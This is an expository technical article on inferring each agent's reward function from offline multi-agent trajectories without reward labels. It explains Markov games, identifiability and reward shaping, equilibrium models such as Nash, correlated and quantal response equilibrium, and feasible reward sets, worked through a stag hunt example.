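# Inferring reward functions from offline multi-agent trajectories without reward labels

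## Joint trajectories with no recorded rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of its behaviour. A reward function represents what the agent is after by assigning a number to each situation and action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies this function, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the inverse problem back to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer of an optimal controller can recover the cost function it minimises. Economists took up related questions in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers followed around the turn of the century.

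The multi-agent version starts from a recording of several agents that act at the same time and hinder or help each other, such as two foraging mice, drivers at a junction or a team of robots. Each may have a different goal, and each chooses its actions partly based on what it expects the others to do. Often the recording is the only data available. *MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which infers rewards from joint recordings of animals and simulated agents, says an animal experiment usually yields a fixed set of trajectories, with no reward labels, no known model of how the situation evolves and no chance to collect more behaviour under a learned policy. Learning under that last restriction is called "offline" learning.

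### The Markov game and its dataset

The standard model for such recordings is the Markov game, which has $n$ agents, a set of states $S$, and a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$. At time $t$, each agent chooses an action without seeing the others' current choices, and these actions form a joint action $a_t = (a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{n,t})$. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Each agent $i$ has its own reward function $r_i(s, a)$, where $a$ is the joint action, so its reward can depend on what every agent did. With a single agent, the model is a Markov decision process, the setting of most reinforcement learning.

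A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ gives the probability of each of agent $i$'s actions in each state; the joint policy $\pi$ collects the policies of all agents. What an agent tries to maximise is its discounted return,

$$G_i = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t, a_t),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 3 at every step forever is worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$. Two further functions describe expected returns. The Q-function $Q_i^\pi(s,a)$ is agent $i$'s expected return if the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$ and follow $\pi$ from then on. The value function $V_i^\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q_i^\pi(s,a)$ over the joint actions that $\pi$ would produce in $s$. One equation ties them together:

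$$Q_i^\pi(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_i^\pi(s').$$

The Q-function is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. In a Markov game, it takes the joint action as an input. Each agent controls only its own part of that action, so unlike in the single-agent problem, it must guess what the others will do before it can use the Q-function to find its best action.

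The dataset is a collection of joint trajectories, each a sequence $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$. Zhang and colleagues use between 500 and 4,000 episodes per task in their simulated tests. One of those tasks is *Simple Spread*, in which two agents move around a plane and try to cover two landmarks between them. A row of such a dataset, with invented numbers, looks like this (the landmarks stay at (0.60, −0.10) and (−0.50, 0.80) throughout):

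| Field | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position at $t$ | (0.20, −0.10) | (−0.55, 0.30) |
| Velocity at $t$ | (0.32, 0.00) | (0.00, 0.24) |
| Action at $t$ | push right | push up |
| Position at $t+1$ | (0.27, −0.10) | (−0.55, 0.37) |
| Velocity at $t+1$ | (0.74, 0.00) | (0.00, 0.68) |
| Reward at $t$ | not recorded | not recorded |

A human reader quickly guesses that each agent is heading for a different landmark. But the reader can't tell from the row whether agent 1 wants its own landmark covered, wants both covered, or only wants to keep away from agent 2.

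Games differ in how the agents' rewards relate. In a cooperative game, such as *Simple Spread*, all agents share one reward function. In a two-agent zero-sum game, one agent's gain is always the other's loss, so $r_1(s,a) = -r_2(s,a)$. In a general-sum game, the rewards have no fixed relation. Zhang and colleagues' example is *Gems*, where two players each earn 1 for collecting a private gem or 6 for collecting a purple gem together. A competitive game need not be zero-sum. In their *Simple Push* task, an adversary tries to keep another agent from a landmark, but the expert players' average returns are 0.722 for the adversary and −7.228 for its opponent, which do not sum to zero.

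A much smaller game will carry the arithmetic. In the stag hunt two hunters choose, at the same moment, whether to go after a stag or a hare. A stag takes both of them. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the game with letters for payoffs; with numbers filled in, and hunter 1's payoff first, it reads:

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
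|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1: stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Hunter 1: hare** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Many textbook versions of this game let a lone hare hunter keep his hare. Giving him 0 instead simplifies the arithmetic, but it also makes the two hunters' payoffs equal in every cell, so the game is technically cooperative. Someone who has only the record of their choices doesn't know this and has to infer a separate payoff table for each hunter.

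### Copying, improving, inferring

Suppose that both hunters went for the hare in 90 of 100 recorded rounds and for the stag in the other 10. An analyst can use this record in three different ways.

Behavioural cloning treats the record as examples of a state and the action that followed, and fits a policy that predicts the action. In a game this small, the policy can be fitted by counting, so each cloned hunter chooses hare with probability 0.9. If the analyst clones the two hunters separately and lets the copies play, they will choose differently in about 18 rounds out of 100 ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$), although the recorded hunters never did. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), writing about single agents in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the more general criticism that cloning needs unreasonably large and varied sets of expert demonstrations before it performs nearly as well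 as the expert.

Offline reinforcement learning also needs a column of payoffs. With payoffs of 1 in the hare rounds and 3 in the stag rounds, an algorithm can recommend the stag every time, although the hunters themselves seldom chose it. The typical danger comes from actions missing from the record. Here, no round shows the payoff when the hunters choose different animals. If an algorithm overestimates that payoff, it has no new rounds to correct the error. Jarboui and Perchet describe how such errors build up in the estimated Q-function until each new policy is no longer guaranteed to improve on the last. They also observe that the true reward or cost function is usually unavailable in the fields where offline learning is most attractive, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

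IRL uses the same data as cloning, but to infer which payoffs would lead sensible hunters to behave this way. The nine-to-one preference for hare might mean that both hunters like hare better than stag, or that each doubted the other would turn up for the stag. Only the second explanation fits the true payoffs of 3 for stag and 1 for hare, but an analyst who models each hunter as acting alone will infer that they like hare better.

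| Task | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | States and actions | Policies that imitate the record |
| Offline reinforcement learning | States, actions and rewards | Policies that may beat the record |
| IRL | States, actions and a model of how the agents choose | A reward function for each agent |

Working offline also rules out the most common IRL method. Jarboui and Perchet describe it as alternating between finding a good policy for the current reward estimate and changing the estimate so that it separates the expert's behaviour from that policy's. Both steps need rollouts, which are new behaviour generated by running the policy, and a fixed dataset can't provide them.

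### Why one agent's behaviour fits many rewards

Even with one agent and unlimited data, IRL is ill-posed because many reward functions account for the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), one of the earliest IRL papers, made this the field's central difficulty. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one, as *Inverse Optimization* (2021) points out for any Markov decision process. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from worse ones. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) proposes a version for fixed data, which takes a policy that is surely poor, such as one that acts at random, and chooses the reward under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward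 but adds no evidence about which of the remaining candidates is true.

A subtler family of alternatives survives the remedy. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and define a new reward

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any trajectory the added terms telescope, because the potential added at one step is subtracted at the next. If the potential is bounded, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains in the return. This term depends only on the starting state, so every policy's return from a given start shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this method, called potential-based shaping, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* as a way to speed up learning with extra rewards. They also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, it is the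 only change guaranteed to keep the best policy the best without further assumptions about the environment.

Rewards in the same family can suggest very different preferences. Suppose an animal walks from its nest through a tunnel to food, where the episode ends. Its true reward is 1 for reaching the food and 0 for everything else, and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the walk has a discounted return of 0.9 from the nest. If the tunnel has a potential of 1 and the other two places have 0, the shaped reward is 0.9 for entering the tunnel, 0 for reaching the food, −0.1 for staying in the tunnel and −1 for turning back. The return from the walk is still 0.9, and all comparisons between actions are unchanged, but the shaped reward suggests that the animal likes tunnels and is indifferent to food.

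### From choice frequencies to value differences

An agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action that is. One that makes mistakes reveals more, provided that its mistakes follow a known pattern. The usual assumption is the softmax policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\lambda\, Q(s,a'))}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the rationality parameter. Near zero the agent chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it comes ever closer to always taking the best action. Cao and colleagues derive the rule from a modified objective, in which the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are; hence the name maximum-entropy policy. (They write it with a temperature, the reciprocal of $\lambda$.) The value function that goes with this objective is the soft value, $V(s) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\sum_a \exp(\lambda\,Q(s,a))$,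 and the Q-function becomes a soft Q-function, with soft values standing in for ordinary ones in the future term. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives

$$\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

The left side is something an analyst can count. Say that an agent at a fork goes left 80 times out of 100 and right 20 times. Subtracting the equation for right from the equation for left removes $V$, and with $\lambda = 1$ leaves

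$$Q(\text{left}) - Q(\text{right}) = \log(0.8/0.2) = \log 4 \approx 1.39.$$

Setting $Q(\text{right}) = 0$ makes the soft value of the fork $\log 5 \approx 1.61$, which is more than either action is worth alone because it includes the entropy bonus. The choice of zero is arbitrary, since values of 11.39 and 10 produce the same 80/20 split. So does a difference of 0.69 with $\lambda = 2$, because the frequencies fix only the product of $\lambda$ and the difference. The estimate also becomes less reliable as behaviour becomes more consistent. Going left 99 times in 100 gives a difference of about 4.6, and going left every time gives no finite estimate.

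$Q$ combines the immediate reward with the value of everything that follows, so a difference in $Q$ does not by itself determine the difference in reward. If the agent's journey ends after either choice, the 1.39 is all immediate reward. If the left path instead leads to a place worth 2 more than the place on the right, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ the future accounts for 1.8 of the difference, and the immediate reward for going left must be about 0.41 lower than for going right. The same hundred choices therefore fit both an agent that gets more immediate reward from going left and one that accepts less immediate reward to reach a better place.

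Cao and colleagues prove that this freedom is complete. Choose any function $v$ of the state whatever, and exactly one reward function has $v$ as its soft value and the observed policy as its optimal policy:

$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

Counting parameters makes the result plausible. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function has $nk$ entries. The policy determines only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to one, so $n$ entries remain free, one per state. According to Cao and colleagues' analysis, some maximum-entropy methods fill this gap by implicitly taking $v$ to be constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent does not look ahead. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same formula, for policies that change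 over a finite period, and uses sparsity and rank priors (preferences for rewards with simple structure) to select one candidate.

A softmax agent's policy reveals more about its reward function than a perfectly optimal agent's does. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which changes to the reward leave each kind of policy unchanged. For a softmax policy, these are potential-based shaping and, where the reward may depend on the next state, any redistribution of reward among next states that preserves each action's expected reward. A perfectly optimal policy is unchanged by these and many other changes, since the rewards of inferior actions can vary freely as long as those actions stay inferior. The extra information from a softmax policy depends on the agent actually following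 the softmax rule, and Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or perfectly softmax.

Cao and colleagues show that two policies for the same reward usually determine that reward up to an added constant, provided the policies come from different discount factors or sufficiently different dynamics. A recording made under one set of conditions does not include the second policy.

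### What an inferred reward is wanted for

According to Skalse and colleagues, remaining ambiguity in the reward is harmless for a given use if all the candidate rewards lead to the same result.

Labelling data is the use of an inferred reward that tolerates the most error. Given a large log of mixed behaviour and a few expert trajectories, one can infer a reward from the experts, compute it for every row of the log, and train a policy on the result with offline reinforcement learning. Jarboui and Perchet describe two earlier methods that instead score each row by how closely it resembles expert behaviour, and they argue that neither solves the IRL problem. If the aim is a good policy for a single agent in the environment where the data was recorded, a shaped reward works as well as the true one. Multiple agents introduce further ambiguities that this equivalence does not cover.

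Shaping is a more serious problem when the inferred rewards are meant to explain behaviour. Zhang and colleagues want an explicit reward function because it specifies which outcomes an animal values and how it trades them off, and because neuroscientists can compare the inferred rewards, trial by trial, with recordings from the brain. A researcher using the shaped reward for the animal in the tunnel would look for a reward signal at the tunnel's mouth, when the true one comes at the food. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more practical kind of explanation, in which engineers use inferred rewards to analyse and debug systems that learned by imitation.

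The classic argument for preferring a reward function to a policy is that it can better predict behaviour when conditions change. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeats Russell's point that a reward function transfers better, because even a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy wrong. Cao and colleagues connect this argument to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when regulation changes, so a model fitted to their old behaviour is misleading about the effects of new rules. The argument holds for the true reward, but not automatically for an inferred one. If the shaped reward in the tunnel example is written as a function of state and action, as many methods do, it assigns 0.9 to walking forward from the nest, because walking forward used to lead into the tunnel. If the entrance is then blocked, each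 attempt still gets a reward of 0.9, so the inferred reward predicts that the animal will push against the blockage forever. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, the expected rewards can be set to any values by choosing a reward function that still fits the old behaviour perfectly.

In a Markov game, the dynamics an agent faces can change without a physical change such as a blocked tunnel. The other agents help determine the next state, so the dynamics change when they alter their behaviour. In a stag hunt, for example, a hunter faces different dynamics once his partner starts coming for the stag.

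## How the agents are assumed to respond to one another

To infer a preference from a hunter's choice, an analyst has to assume something about what the hunter expected his partner to do. The simplest assumption is that the hunter knew how often his partner pursued each animal and treated those frequencies as unaffected by his own choice.

### One single-agent problem per agent

Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this assumption into a method. They first estimate every agent's policy from the record, for instance by behavioural cloning. Then they take one agent at a time and hold the others at their estimated policies. Let $a_{-i}$ stand for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $\pi_{-i}$ for their policies. Agent $i$ then faces an ordinary Markov decision process with

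$$P_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}), \qquad \bar r_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

Both are averages over the other agents' usual actions in that state. The analyst can then use a single-agent IRL method to infer $\bar r_i$, and repeat this for each agent.

Fu and colleagues assume that the recorded agents were already playing an equilibrium, so that none could do better by changing only its own policy. They also assume that the single-agent method closely reproduces each agent's returns. Under these assumptions, they prove that the recorded behaviour is an equilibrium of the inferred rewards, up to a small error. The method doesn't require solving the game for an equilibrium, which saves a great deal of computation, and it works even if the game has several equilibria.

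A second guarantee, that policies trained on the inferred rewards come close to an equilibrium of the true game, holds only if the agents cannot affect each other's transitions. This condition is always met in a one-shot game like the stag hunt, but rarely in a Markov game. The method was tested anyway on *Keep-Away*, in which one player heads for a landmark and an adversary tries to block it. The trained policies had a Nash gap (the most that either player could gain by deviating) of about 0.07, compared with 41 for random policies. But the player heading for the landmark averaged a return of −6.50, compared with −3.84 for the recorded player, so a small Nash gap does not mean that the policies reproduce the original behaviour.

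Errors in the cloned policies can also cause errors in returns. Fu and colleagues show that if each policy is off by at most $c$ in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions), the resulting error in returns is at most $2 r_{\max} N c/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $N$ is the number of agents and $r_{\max}$ the largest reward. With two agents, rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $c = 0.01$, the bound is 4, and the highest possible return is 10. This is a worst case, but an analyst with a fixed dataset can't run the policies to find out how much smaller the actual error is.

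A more serious problem is that the inferred reward no longer depends on what the other agents do. Fu and colleagues show this with the game of Chicken, where two drivers approach a crossing and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight gains if the other swerves, but if both go straight, each gets a reward of −10. When driver 1 always swerves and driver 2 always goes straight in the recorded data, the method infers that driver 1 gets 0.255 for swerving and −0.245 for going straight, whatever driver 2 does, and that driver 2 has the opposite preference. These rewards explain the recorded behavior perfectly but omit the conflict between the drivers.

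The same problem arises in the stag hunt record, which has 90 hare rounds and 10 stag rounds. Each hunter seems to face a partner who independently chooses stag with probability 0.1. Under the true payoffs, the average reward is then $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ for stag and 0.9 for hare, although every stag round in the record gave a reward of 3.

Rewards of this kind are least reliable when an agent meets new partners. In a simulated auction with four bidders, where the winner pays the highest bid, Fu and colleagues lowered the rivals' average valuations and had one bidder play using the reward inferred from the old auction. With a neural-network reward, the bidder earned 0.366, no better than a copy of its old bidding policy (0.386), while equilibrium play earned 0.464. When only the bidder's own average valuation had to be inferred, it earned 0.458. They argue that behaviour in the old auction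 was enough to determine that one number, but not a neural-network reward.

### Nash and correlated equilibrium

The alternative is to keep the full payoff table and specify how the agents' policies fit together. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the policies of the others. For every agent $i$, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

$$V_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s) \;\ge\; V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s).$$

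The stag hunt has three such equilibria: both hunters choose stag, both choose hare, or each chooses stag with probability 1/4. In the third, either choice has an average reward of 3/4 ($3 \times 1/4$ for stag and $1 \times 3/4$ for hare), so neither hunter can gain by changing strategy. An analyst who assumes a Nash equilibrium and sees both hunters always choose hare learns only that hare is the better choice against a partner who hunts hare.

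The 90/10 record is not a Nash equilibrium, because the agents in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently and these hunters did not. It is, however, a correlated equilibrium, a concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Suppose that both hunters watch the sky, and go for the stag only on clear mornings. A hunter who sees a clear sky knows that his partner will come for the stag, so he does best to come too, and on a cloudy morning the same goes for the hare. In general, a joint distribution $\pi(a)$ over actions is a correlated equilibrium of a one-shot game if, for every agent $i$ and every pair of actions $a_i$ and $a_i'$,

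$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \pi(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[r_i(a_i,a_{-i}) - r_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big] \ge 0.$$

An agent whose signal points to $a_i$ thus gains nothing by playing $a_i'$ instead. Yu and colleagues note that many procedures in which agents learn separately lead to correlated equilibria rather than Nash equilibria. Correlated equilibrium is therefore an attractive assumption for recordings of agents that have adapted to each other, though the recorded state may not include the signal they respond to.

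Neither concept allows for mistakes. If a hunter who prefers hare hunts stag by mistake once in a hundred rounds, an analyst who assumes a Nash equilibrium has to conclude that he is exactly indifferent between the two, because players in a Nash equilibrium never choose an inferior action with positive probability.

### Quantal response equilibrium

The economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed the quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in 1995 to allow for such mistakes. It applies the softmax rule to every agent at once:

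$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\!\big(\lambda_i\, \bar Q_i(s,a_i)\big)}{\sum_{a_i'} \exp\!\big(\lambda_i\, \bar Q_i(s,a_i')\big)}, \qquad \bar Q_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

The quantity $\bar Q_i$ is the marginalised value of an action, meaning its long-run value averaged over what the other agents are expected to do. Each agent makes mistakes but correctly anticipates how often the others make them. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) interprets the mistakes as the result of random Gumbel noise perturbing the payoffs. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) instead describes a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) as a Nash equilibrium of a modified game in which every agent also earns a bonus for the entropy of its policy.

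In the stag hunt, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that hunters 1 and 2 choose stag. Stag is worth $3q$ to hunter 1 and hare $1-q$, a difference of $4q-1$. With rationality parameters of 0.5 for hunter 1 and 1 for hunter 2, the equilibrium has to satisfy

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5(4q-1)}}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(4p-1)}}.$$

No simple formula gives the answer, but repeated substitution finds it. If both hunters start at 0.5, the first pass gives 0.62 and 0.73, the second gives 0.72 and 0.82, and the values settle at about 0.78 and 0.89. Hunter 2 goes for the stag more often, even though he has the less reliable partner, because he makes fewer mistakes.

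### When the equilibrium is unique

The example comes from the February 2025 version of the paper by Freihaut and Ramponi. (Their formula divides payoffs by the two parameters, but one gets their probabilities only by multiplying.) They use entropy regularisation, the bonus just described, because they hold that it leaves a game with a single equilibrium, so an analyst would not have to work out which of several equilibria the agents had settled on.

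For parameters of 0.5 and 1 they are right about the stag hunt. If both parameters are 5, they are not. Two hunters with the same payoffs and the same parameter must choose stag equally often in any QRE of this game, so the two equations reduce to one:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-5(4p-1)}}.$$

It has three solutions, at about 0.008, 0.171 and 0.9999997. In the first, hunters almost never try for the stag because their partners almost never do, and in the last they almost always do. At the middle solution, the partner chooses stag with probability 0.171, so stag is worth 0.51 and hare 0.83. Five times the difference between stag and hare is about −1.58, which the softmax rule converts back to a probability of 0.171, confirming the solution.

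The entropy bonus pulls each hunter towards choosing at random, while the payoffs favour matching the other hunter. A small rise in $q$ raises $p$ by at most $\lambda_1$ times as much, and a small rise in $p$ raises $q$ by at most $\lambda_2$ times as much. If the product $\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is below 1, each round of adjustments is smaller than the last, and the adjustments can only settle at a single QRE. Parameters of 0.5 and 1 meet this condition, since their product is 0.5. The condition is stricter than necessary. If the two parameters are equal, the stag hunt has a single QRE until they reach about 3.59.

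According to *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023), every finite game has at least one QRE. There are two main ways to ensure that it has only one. The first is to assume that the agents' choices are noisy enough. In any finite one-shot game, the QRE is unique if the rationality parameters are sufficiently low, but how low depends on the size of the payoffs. In a Markov game, the relevant payoffs are long-run values, which can be $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as large as a single reward, so the parameters may have to be much lower.

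The other way to guarantee a single solution is to assume that the agents have opposed interests. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes a two-player zero-sum game as one function that player 1 maximises and player 2 minimises. The entropy terms make this function strictly concave in player 1's policy and strictly convex in player 2's, so the game has only one solution at any positive level of noise, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) also states. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* reports the same result for zero-sum games on networks, where each agent plays against its neighbours. The guarantee does not extend to cooperative games like the stag hunt or to general-sum games.

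How much this matters depends on the method. Suppose an algorithm tests a candidate reward by solving for its QRE and comparing the solution with the record. Given the true payoffs and $\lambda = 5$, it might find the stag equilibrium when the recorded hunters nearly always chose hare, and so reject the true payoffs. An algorithm that inserts the partner's observed frequencies into the softmax rule avoids this problem because it never solves the game, but it still has to keep data from different groups separate. If half of the recorded pairs had settled on stag and half on hare, the pooled frequencies would be close to 0.5. The softmax rule would then imply that a hunter whose partner chooses stag half the time finds both animals equally good, whereas with the true payoffs stag would be worth 1.5 to him and hare 0.5.

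### Taking turns to respond

Yu and colleagues get a unique answer by changing the model. They wanted an explicit distribution over joint actions, whose fit to the data they could maximise, whereas a QRE is only whatever happens to solve a set of equations. Their logistic stochastic best-response equilibrium starts from agents who take turns revising their choices. Each looks at the others' current actions, rather than their average behaviour, and chooses again with probability

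$$P(a_i \mid a_{-i}) = \frac{\exp(\lambda\, r_i(a_i,a_{-i}))}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp(\lambda\, r_i(a_i',a_{-i}))}.$$

After many revisions, the frequencies of the joint actions settle into one distribution, whatever the starting point, and that distribution is the equilibrium. For Markov games, Yu and colleagues replace the reward with a long-run value and work backwards from the last time step. (Their algorithm, MA-AIRL, builds on this concept.)

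When the agents share one reward, the probability of a joint action is proportional to $\exp(\lambda\, r(a))$. In the stag hunt with $\lambda = 1$, both hunters choose stag 81% of the time, both choose hare 11% of the time, and they choose differently the remaining 8%. When rewards differ, there may be no single joint distribution that fits every agent's response rule, in which case the resulting distribution matches the rules only approximately.

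This model cannot represent a pair of hunters stuck on hare. With $\lambda = 5$, both choose hare about once in 22,000 rounds, whereas in a QRE with the same payoffs and parameter they can both choose it 98% of the time. An analyst who applies the model with $\lambda = 1$ to the 90/10 record has to conclude that a shared hare is worth $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ more than a shared stag. For cooperative games, then, the model's uniqueness comes from assuming that the most common joint action is the one the agents like best.

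### Limited reasoning and learned beliefs

All of these equilibria require the agents' expectations, or their reactions, to fit together. People meeting for the first time at a motorway junction have had no chance to arrive at such a fit. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, use a level-$k$ model instead. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects. A level-1 driver expects everyone else to be at level 0 and responds by the softmax rule, a level-2 driver expects level 1, and so on:

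$$\pi_i^{k}(a_i \mid s) \propto \exp\!\big(\lambda_i\, Q_i^{k}(s,a_i)\big), \quad \text{where } Q_i^{k} \text{ averages over the others' level-}(k-1)\text{ policies.}$$

Each level's behavior is computed from the level below, so there is no equation with several solutions, and the assumed level-0 behavior determines the outcome. In the stag hunt with $\lambda = 5$, if a level-0 hunter chooses at random, a level-1 hunter goes for the stag 99% of the time. If the level-0 hunter goes for the stag only 10% of the time, a level-1 hunter does so 5% of the time and a level-2 hunter 2%, and higher levels approach the hare equilibrium. They approach the stag equilibrium instead when the level-0 probability of going for the stag exceeds 0.171, the middle solution found above.

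Tian and colleagues infer each driver's level along with the rewards. They start with equal probabilities for all levels and, after each action, multiply each level's probability by the likelihood of that action at that level. They applied this to 30 recorded merges in real traffic. According to the inferred rewards, the merging driver balanced progress, comfort and safety, while the driver already in the lane cared mainly about progress and comfort. When they assumed that everyone was at level 1, the weights for both drivers shifted towards safety and comfort. The drivers' true rewards are unknown, so calling this shift a bias assumes that the model with inferred levels is the better one. That model did predict more accurately whether drivers would yield in held-out merges, at 93% against 73% for the level-1 model. However, it keeps each driver's level fixed during a merge, and Tian and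 colleagues noticed that some drivers seemed to compete for the upper hand in the first moments.

In a longer interaction, agents can learn what their partners want. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, assume that each teammate starts with a list of possible reward profiles for the other and updates a belief $b$ over them. After seeing the partner take action $a$ following history $\zeta$,

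$$b'(m) \propto P(a \mid m, \zeta)\, b(m \mid \zeta),$$

where $m$ is a profile. The value of an agent's own action now depends on its current belief as well as on the state. Wu and colleagues reconstruct these beliefs from the record, then solve one single-agent problem per teammate, with the partner simulated according to the belief held at each moment.

They tested the method on simulated rescue missions in which a medic and an explorer had to evacuate victims together. When they assumed that each agent believed its partner had the opposite of its true goals, the inferred reward weights never converged. With a reasonable list of possible profiles for the partner, the weights converged and produced behaviour similar to the original, even when the list left out the true profile. The weights matched their true values less closely. The explorer's true weight on evacuating victims was 0.50,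 but the method inferred 0.76 when it used the partner's exact reward, and 0.17 when it had to infer the partner's profile from a list that included the true one. A failure to converge can therefore be a sign that the belief model is badly wrong, but convergence doesn't show that it is right.

### Caution mistaken for dislike

A wrong belief model can also fit the data perfectly. Suppose a hunter has the true payoffs of the stag hunt and a rationality parameter of 1. Past partners have let him down, so he believes his new partner will come for the stag only 10% of the time. His expected payoff is then 0.3 for stag and 0.9 for hare. With a difference of −0.6, the softmax rule gives him a 35% chance of going for the stag.

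In fact the new partner comes for the stag 90% of the time. An analyst sees this in the record and assumes, as the QRE requires, that the hunter knows it too. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the analyst already know that a shared hare is worth 1 and a mismatch 0, so that only the value $x$ of a shared stag is missing. The observed 35% again implies a difference of −0.6, which gives

$$0.9x - 0.1 = -0.6, \qquad x \approx -0.56.$$

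The analyst concludes that the hunter would rather go home with nothing than share a stag. With the hunter's actual belief, the same observation gives $0.1x - 0.9 = -0.6$, so $x = 3$. Both values of $x$ reproduce his choices exactly, but they lead to different predictions about what he will do once he learns to trust his partner. Under the true payoff, he will then go for the stag 93% of the time. The analyst, who thinks the hunter already trusts his partner, expects him to keep doing so only 35% of the time.

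## Which reward functions fit the same behaviour

The cautious hunter's choices fitted two very different payoffs because the analyst was wrong about his beliefs. Even if the analyst knows how often each hunter expected the other to come for the stag, many payoff tables still fit. The shaping ambiguity of the single-agent problem remains, and a game adds another ambiguity because the data contain little or no evidence about what an agent would have earned had its partners behaved differently.

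### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains all reward functions that are consistent with the observed behaviour. For agents in a Nash equilibrium $\pi$ of a Markov game, Freihaut and Ramponi define it as

$$\mathcal R(\pi)=\Big\{(r_1,\dots,r_n)\;:\; V_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s)\ \ge\ V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s)\ \text{ for every } i,\ s \text{ and } \pi_i'\Big\},$$

where the values are computed from the candidate rewards. This is the usual equilibrium condition, but with known policies and unknown rewards. A reward of zero for everyone belongs to the set. So does every shaped version of the true rewards, and each agent can have its own potential.

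Suppose that both hunters always go for the stag. The game has only one state and one round, so the definition reduces to two inequalities:

$$r_1(\text{stag},\text{stag}) \ge r_1(\text{hare},\text{stag}), \qquad r_2(\text{stag},\text{stag}) \ge r_2(\text{stag},\text{hare}).$$

Only four of the eight entries in the two payoff tables appear here. Hunter 1's payoffs for rounds in which hunter 2 goes for the hare can be anything. Those rounds never happened, and the equilibrium condition only compares what hunter 1 did with what he could have done while hunter 2 hunted the stag.

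Freihaut and Ramponi give two examples of feasible payoffs that turn the stag hunt into a different game:

| Hunter 1, hunter 2 | True payoffs | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

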